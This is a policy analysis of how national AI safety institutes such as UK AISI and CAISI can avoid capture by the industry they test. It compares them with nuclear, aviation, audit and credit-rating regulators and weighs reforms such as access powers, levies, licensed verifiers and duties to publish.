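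### What researchers have concluded about the institutes

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues produced an early comparison of the British, American and Japanese institutes, with briefer coverage of similar bodies elsewhere. They drew heavily on official documents to describe what the institutes had in common. They warned about capture but did not estimate how large the risk is, since they did not rate the quality of the tests or look for altered findings.

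They suggested that a second wave of institutes might give innovation more weight, possibly beginning with France. The first wave also shifted this way, in CAISI's new mandate and the draft mission for Japan's institute.

Araujo and colleagues also thought institutes could reduce the risk of capture by being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies. CAISI's experience shows a limit to that advice, because politicians ended its transparency even though it had no regulatory powers.

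In April 2026, Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute, asked six questions drawn from political theory about each of six ways of governing AI. He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. UK AISI was the only one of the five countries' institutes he rated. The most useful comparison here is between UK AISI, American regulation of medical devices that use AI, and AI companies' voluntary promises.

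| Dimension | Question | UK AISI | US medical device regulation | Companies' voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it justify its decisions in terms that people could reasonably accept? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand answers and impose consequences? | Adequate | Strong | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, limit or halt the AI? | Failing | Strong | Strained |
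| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the right level? | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Would it hold up under stress? | Strained | Strained | Failing |

The companies' promises score better than UK AISI on corrigibility because companies can correct their own models. This rating is odd, since Rost's question was about correction by outsiders, and no outsider could compel a company to act under those promises either. He accepts that a reviewer could reasonably rate them "failing" too. UK AISI scored badly because ministers deliberately withheld a power from it, so its score is better evidence about the British system than about the quality of the testers' work.

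Rost acknowledges other limits. He developed the framework and did all the rating himself, and he wants others to repeat the exercise. He also can't tell whether governance gets weaker because the AI is more capable or because governments have designed weaker institutions for it. None of his six questions directly measures the effect of a government's economic hopes.

He noted that if a developer refused to give the institute a model before release, no rule required anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Five months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and the public learned this from the Financial Times.

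### The 2024 critique, and what has changed

Some of the most detailed criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had requested to their latest models. When testers got access, they could usually only send a model prompts and read its answers, without seeing its training data.

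The institute's critics also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another with different safety features. Many evaluators told these critics that current tests served companies better than they served the public or regulators, because companies care most about performance and their own reputations. This is evidence that industry can influence what testers look for without asking them to soften a report.

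The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give UK AISI and other regulators the power to demand models and training data, and to block releases that seemed too unsafe.

Access has improved a great deal since then. The AI Security Institute says it has tested more than 30 leading models, and Anthropic and OpenAI now give it far more access than customers have. It is less clear whether testers see much training data, or how often they can confirm that they tested the version customers get.

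According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2026 and found that UK AISI had world-class technical capacity but still relied on voluntary cooperation and had little connection to regulatory action. The loss of access two months later made the criticism about voluntary cooperation look stronger.

### The case for staying close to companies

Defenders of the institutes argue that this technical capacity comes from their close ties with companies. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, says that hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped UK AISI win companies' trust. The institute had access to GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users develop biological weapons. This early access gave OpenAI time to fix them all before launch.

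The article's author held a public policy fellowship named after Google, whose models the institute tests. She quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company. Neither is disinterested, but people with inside knowledge of AI testing often have ties like these.

Europe's experience partly supports the argument. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could test Anthropic's Mythos 5, whereas UK AISI tested it before launch. UK AISI may have gotten access sooner because it had a better relationship with the company, though it had also been doing this kind of work for longer. The institute says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous and reproducible.

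Good relationships have limits, however. Bradley called UK AISI's partnership with the American government "very robust", yet the White House asked companies to make the institute wait for new models. The GPT-5 case mainly shows that close ties help testers find flaws and get them fixed. It doesn't show that an institute would publish a flaw the company refused to fix.

Some supporters would like UK AISI to work more closely with industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with creating Inspect, free testing software that several other national institutes use. They want it to help British assurance companies become trusted suppliers, partly by setting requirements for government contracts, and they accept that ministers would have to widen its mandate first. The institute could do this well, but doing so would move it closer to Singapore's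 model, where the public body that promotes good testing also wants the testing business to grow.

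## Ways to separate testing from promotion, and the evidence for them

Other industries before AI have had one public body both promote and check them. The United States tried this with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and later separated the two jobs in each case, at least on paper.

### Nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and license the stations as safe. In the mid-1960s it had scientists update an earlier estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do. The new estimates were worse because reactors had become larger. The commission withheld them for about eight years, though it published nothing false, and released them only in 1973, after campaigners demanded them.

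Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in a 1974 law. Safety licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Many of the staff moved to the new agencies and brought their habits with them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. The separation also has not stayed complete. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

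The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. FAA staff had suggested months earlier that the agency re-examine the airline's fitness to fly. After the crash, the transportation secretary told the public that ValuJet was safe, but the airline stopped flying about five weeks later under pressure from the FAA.

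Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties that October and made safety its highest priority. The legislators who negotiated the text wrote that they meant to change only how the public saw the agency, not how it worked. The FAA continued to let manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a US House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Changing the mandate had done little to reduce the agency's dependence on Boeing for expertise.

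The Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. The royalties earned the government billions of dollars a year, so anything that slowed drilling cost it money. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in the royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight.

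By the end of 2011 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, had divided the Minerals Management Service into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. All three stayed in his department, so one politician was still responsible for both revenue and inspections. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office left it in a similar position, because that department also handles AI strategy.

People study these three agencies because something went wrong, so their histories don't prove that dual mandates cause disasters. A fair test would also include agencies that kept both jobs and had no disaster. The histories do suggest that splitting an agency is easier than changing where its experts come from, and that governments tend to wait for a scandal or an accident before they act.

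### Britain's financial regulators go the other way

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's financial regulator had a duty of this kind, to take account of the country's competitive position. The Treasury later blamed part of the regulatory failure that led up to the crisis on excessive concern for competitiveness, and Parliament dropped the requirement in 2012. Britain has since brought back a version of it.

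In 2023 Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the successor bodies, an objective to support growth and international competitiveness. The objective is secondary, so the FCA should pursue it only as far as is compatible with its main duties, such as protecting consumers and keeping markets honest. This ranking is a clearer safeguard than any at Singapore's IMDA, whose founding law lists promotion and regulation side by side.

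Even a secondary growth objective changes a regulator's decisions. When the FCA relaxed the rules for companies listing on the London stock market in 2024, it said openly that the new rules allowed greater risk, and that this suited an economy that needed to grow. An AI institute with a secondary growth objective might make similar choices about what to test. A written objective is still better than an unwritten one, because the institute would at least have to defend those choices in public.

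### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep testers honest comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

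The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

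Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Across the pollutants studied, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The reforms cut that to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

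The researchers made the changes as a package, so we can't tell exactly how much each one contributed. The measurements were also simpler than most AI tests. A second technician measuring emissions from the same chimney can expect a similar reading, but two competent teams attacking the same chatbot may find different weaknesses.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and they once earned their money by selling these ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's did not follow until 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

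*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, before and after Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average before the switch. Afterward they rose, and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

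Using Moody's as a comparison helps rule out the possibility that all bonds had become safer. But the payment systems were not assigned at random, and a higher rating isn't necessarily wrong. Kalkar and colleagues describe the incentive's effect before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its business to another.

### What carries over to a tax-funded institute

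UK AISI and CAISI don't depend on fees from the companies they test, so neither study is direct evidence that these institutes are lenient. The results apply much more closely to Singapore's private testing firms, which companies pay and help to choose.

Public funding protects a national institute from depending on developers for money, but developers can still influence who tests their models. A developer can't sack the institute, but unless the law requires access, it can decide whether the institute sees a model at all. It can also publicise tests by whichever institute, nonprofit or consultancy treats it best.

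Repeat testing could also work for public institutes. In the data-centre example, leaving a weakness out of a report gained the country £40 million, with a 5% chance of discovery and a £100 million loss if the omission came out. Suppose an independent team rechecks 20% of the institute's reports, always notices an omission and always publishes it. The chance of discovery becomes

1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%,

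and the expected loss is £24 million. Omission still looks worthwhile. The team would have to recheck about 37% of reports to change that. Rechecking 20% may have been enough in Gujarat because the other reforms had already removed most of what an auditor could gain from lying. For an AI institute, random checks would probably need to come with some protection from ministers who want the investment.

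### Six proposals for AI

Each of the main proposals for AI testing fixes a different part of the problem. The last column covers a foreign government's ability to block access, as the White House did in September 2026.

| Proposal | What it repairs | What it leaves | Effect on a foreign veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand models | Access | Mandate, money, people, publication | Helps only with models offered in the country |
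| A regulator separate from the institute | Mandate | Money, people, publication; access unless the regulator can compel it | None |
| Funding by levy | Money, if ministers can't withhold it | Mandate, access, people, publication | None |
| Licensed private verifiers | Money, if companies don't choose them; some of the shortage of people | Mandate; access and publication unless a law covers them | Little |
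| Cooling-off periods | People | Mandate, access, money, publication | None |
| Duty to publish | Publication | Mandate, access, money, people | None, but the public would hear about it |

### A legal right to see models

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed British case for new powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. They found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety.

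The committee listed ten gaps in British law. They include the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, of a duty to report incidents and of a power to halt deployment. Others concern evidence of safety before release, the use of powerful models inside the companies that build them, and extra safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. (Once a developer lets people download a model, it can't recall the copies.)

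The institute's weakest point is that it relies on companies' goodwill to get models to test. If it had the power to demand models, its testers would have less reason to soften a report to keep that goodwill. They would still need some cooperation, because a developer could comply slowly or hand over a model without explaining how its safeguards work.

None of the ten gaps concerns ministers' control over the institute. A law could therefore give the testers every model they wanted and still let a minister narrow their remit or delay their reports. The committee also made its case for reform partly on economic grounds, as a business committee might be expected to. It argued that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

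Ministers have moved towards the committee's view but have not adopted its remedy. In January 2026 an MP asked what ministers could do to delay or prohibit a model that UK AISI thought might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government believed in regulating AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That approach covers organisations using AI, such as a hospital with a chatbot, much better than it covers a developer about to release a model.

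By 23 September, Narayan (2026) was telling the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, he said Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own systems. He announced stronger cyber defences and a team to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, but neither gives testers a right to see a model. Officials appeared before the committee the next day, and Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government had not decided "how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

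Andy Burnham's four guardrails, announced on 30 November, include independent checks. But the Prime Minister's Office described him as asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. He also set up a new committee of ministers, which he chairs, to both make the most of AI and keep it safe, so the same ministers are again responsible for promotion and control. By convention, the government has until January to answer the MPs' report in full.

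The European Union already has the power that the committee found missing in Britain. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

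The Commission can use these powers to evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a serious risk. They do not provide for routine testing before every release. The EU has therefore fixed much of the access problem, but the AI Office, which does this work, still has a dual mandate because it also helps European companies develop and adopt AI.

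### A separate regulator

If the institute became a regulator, it would gain power but could lose the technical focus and informal contact with developers that make it useful. A separate regulator could use the institute's findings to decide whether to restrict a model. Testers would then report what they saw without having to weigh the consequences of stopping a launch.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't ground an aircraft. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the transportation secretary must reply, usually within 90 days. The secretary can reject a recommendation, but only on the record. Britain could adopt a similar rule for UK AISI without giving it any power over companies.

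A regulator could also cover risks that the institute no longer concentrates on. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that nobody coordinates them. The committee also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to spot a problem. It was especially worried about discrimination, which ministers removed from the institute's focus in 2025. The government had two months to reply but missed the mid-November deadline.

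Developers may tell testers less if they expect the information to reach a regulator. This drawback is serious under a voluntary system but smaller if the law requires disclosure. A separate regulator also needs to answer to different politicians from those who promote the industry. South Korea's science ministry funds home-grown models, so a new regulator under the same minister would change little.

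### Making the industry pay

Under a levy, which Kalkar and colleagues propose for private verifiers, developers would pay a fee set by law and have no say over who tests them. An administrator outside the companies' control would collect the money, then choose and pay the evaluator. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto. This arrangement is similar to the Gujarat reforms.

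They argue that developers should be charged because these companies create the risks, profit from the products and know most about them. The same design could fund a public institute. If six developers shared UK AISI's £66 million a year equally, each would pay £11 million, a very small expense for the largest of them.

A levy doesn't by itself protect an institute from the firms that pay it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their medicines since 1992, and every five years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) negotiates the programme's terms with the industry, including target dates for decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. A similar agreement in AI might promise developers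 a verdict within two weeks, which would suit them better than it would suit the testers.

A levy also needs protection from ministers. If the Treasury can keep the proceeds or cut the institute's budget by the same amount, the institute is no more secure than before. A multi-year settlement funded from general taxation could protect the institute just as well, without giving developers a reason to see themselves as its customers.

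### Licensed private verifiers

Several American states have turned to private evaluators, and Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.

The Illinois law requires audits, whereas UK AISI's tests are voluntary. But according to Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of state laws, it names no body to license the auditors. If developers choose their own auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the experiment. Much will then depend on how "financially independent" is interpreted, because an auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still want next year's contract.

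California's SB 813, adopted in September, creates an official status for verifiers who can show expertise, independence and sound methods, but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. Because a favourable finding helps them in court, companies have more reason to choose a lenient verifier.

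Two proposals in Congress would add federal licensing of verifiers. A bill introduced in July would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department. An earlier discussion draft would have CAISI do most of the licensing. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the usual penalties for careless work. Under either proposal, Commerce would decide who can be a verifier while also promoting American AI exports.

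The companies have their own views on what should count as a failure. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill Anthropic proposed to Congress would allow government action only when an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That threshold would probably exclude a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

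In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham raises the same possibility for his independent experts. Working inside a company should help evaluators see more, but it could also strengthen the friendships and shared assumptions that make it hard to judge the company harshly.

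Kalkar and colleagues want a licensing body that does no evaluations itself, an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, and a ban on verifiers selling advice to the companies they check. These are sensible precautions, though some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market for evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British version in which UK AISI would help set requirements for testing the AI used in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Leaving certification to another body is wise, but the institute would still have a stake in the firms' success, and its experts would have less time for frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

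### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from joining a company for some months after they leave government. Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic strengthened the case for one, but he was a policy adviser, and the evidence on people who do technical checks is mixed.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, had generally been tougher in their cases if they later joined firms that defended clients against it, as if they were advertising their skill. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and were also more generous to other firms that might hire them.

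One possible reason for the difference is visibility. A lawyer who wins a hard case can impress even the other side, but few people notice when an examiner makes a generous decision. AI testers do both visible and less visible work. They can get public credit for breaking a model's safeguards, but few people would notice if they agreed to leave something out of a report as a favour.

A long ban would suit UK AISI poorly, because it recruits people by persuading them to accept lower pay for a government "tour of duty". A shorter, paid ban might be affordable. If 20 testers on £145,000 a year left annually, paying each of them for six months would cost £1.45 million, about 2% of the institute's budget. American federal employees are already subject to a cheaper rule. They must stand aside from matters affecting a company once they start discussing a job with it, which is when a tester has most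 reason to be lenient.

### A duty to publish

Parliamentary committees have proposed milder versions of this idea. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for better governance and transparency at the institute to guard against capture, according to Burges Salmon. That year a Commons committee called on the government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, according to Wired-Gov. The government could do this without a new law. Under that rule, ministers would have had to announce in September 2026 that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test, a fact that instead came out through the Financial Times.

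A fuller duty would cover findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and the oversight body receive everything, while the public gets a short statement in a fixed form. That statement would have to cover what the evaluators tested, the overall result and the limits of the work. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not improve its result by withholding information.

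A fixed form for reports matters because readers would notice an answer left blank. If every report had to state whether testers knew of a serious weakness that remained at launch, an institute could hide one only by lying. In the data-centre example, lying was far riskier than leaving something out.

Someone other than the minister would also have to control the timing of publication. Britain already does this with official statistics. Professional statisticians decide what to release and when, and announce the date in advance. Security would require exceptions. A minister who could grant them alone might also use them to hold back embarrassing results, so Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which already sees secret material, could review the exceptions.

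By contrast, the American government has disclosed its framework for reviewing models before release only to the companies taking part, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The companies can therefore comment on how the government judges them, while researchers and customers can't.

A duty to publish test results works badly unless the institute also has a legal right of access, because developers that can refuse a test may do so once they know the results will be published.

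### The limits of national law

In *Guardrails for growth*, the MPs acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Britain could ban those companies from selling untested models to British customers. But if the US government told an American company not to share a model with British testers, the ban would keep the model out of Britain without giving the testers access to it. The ban would have even less effect on a model that a company offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

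A threat of exclusion is more persuasive when the market is large. The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy and Britain for about 3%, so a developer would give up far more by staying out of the EU than out of Britain. But few companies would defy their own government to keep access to either market.

The British government has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips, computing and skills, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. But owning chips doesn't give a country access to another country's unreleased models.

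The remaining route is an agreement between governments. The committee is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. A useful convention would commit governments not to block one another's testers and limit how long a security review could delay them. In return, Britain could offer to share the findings of its institute, which has more capacity than CAISI. But the United States would have to give up a power it used as recently as September.
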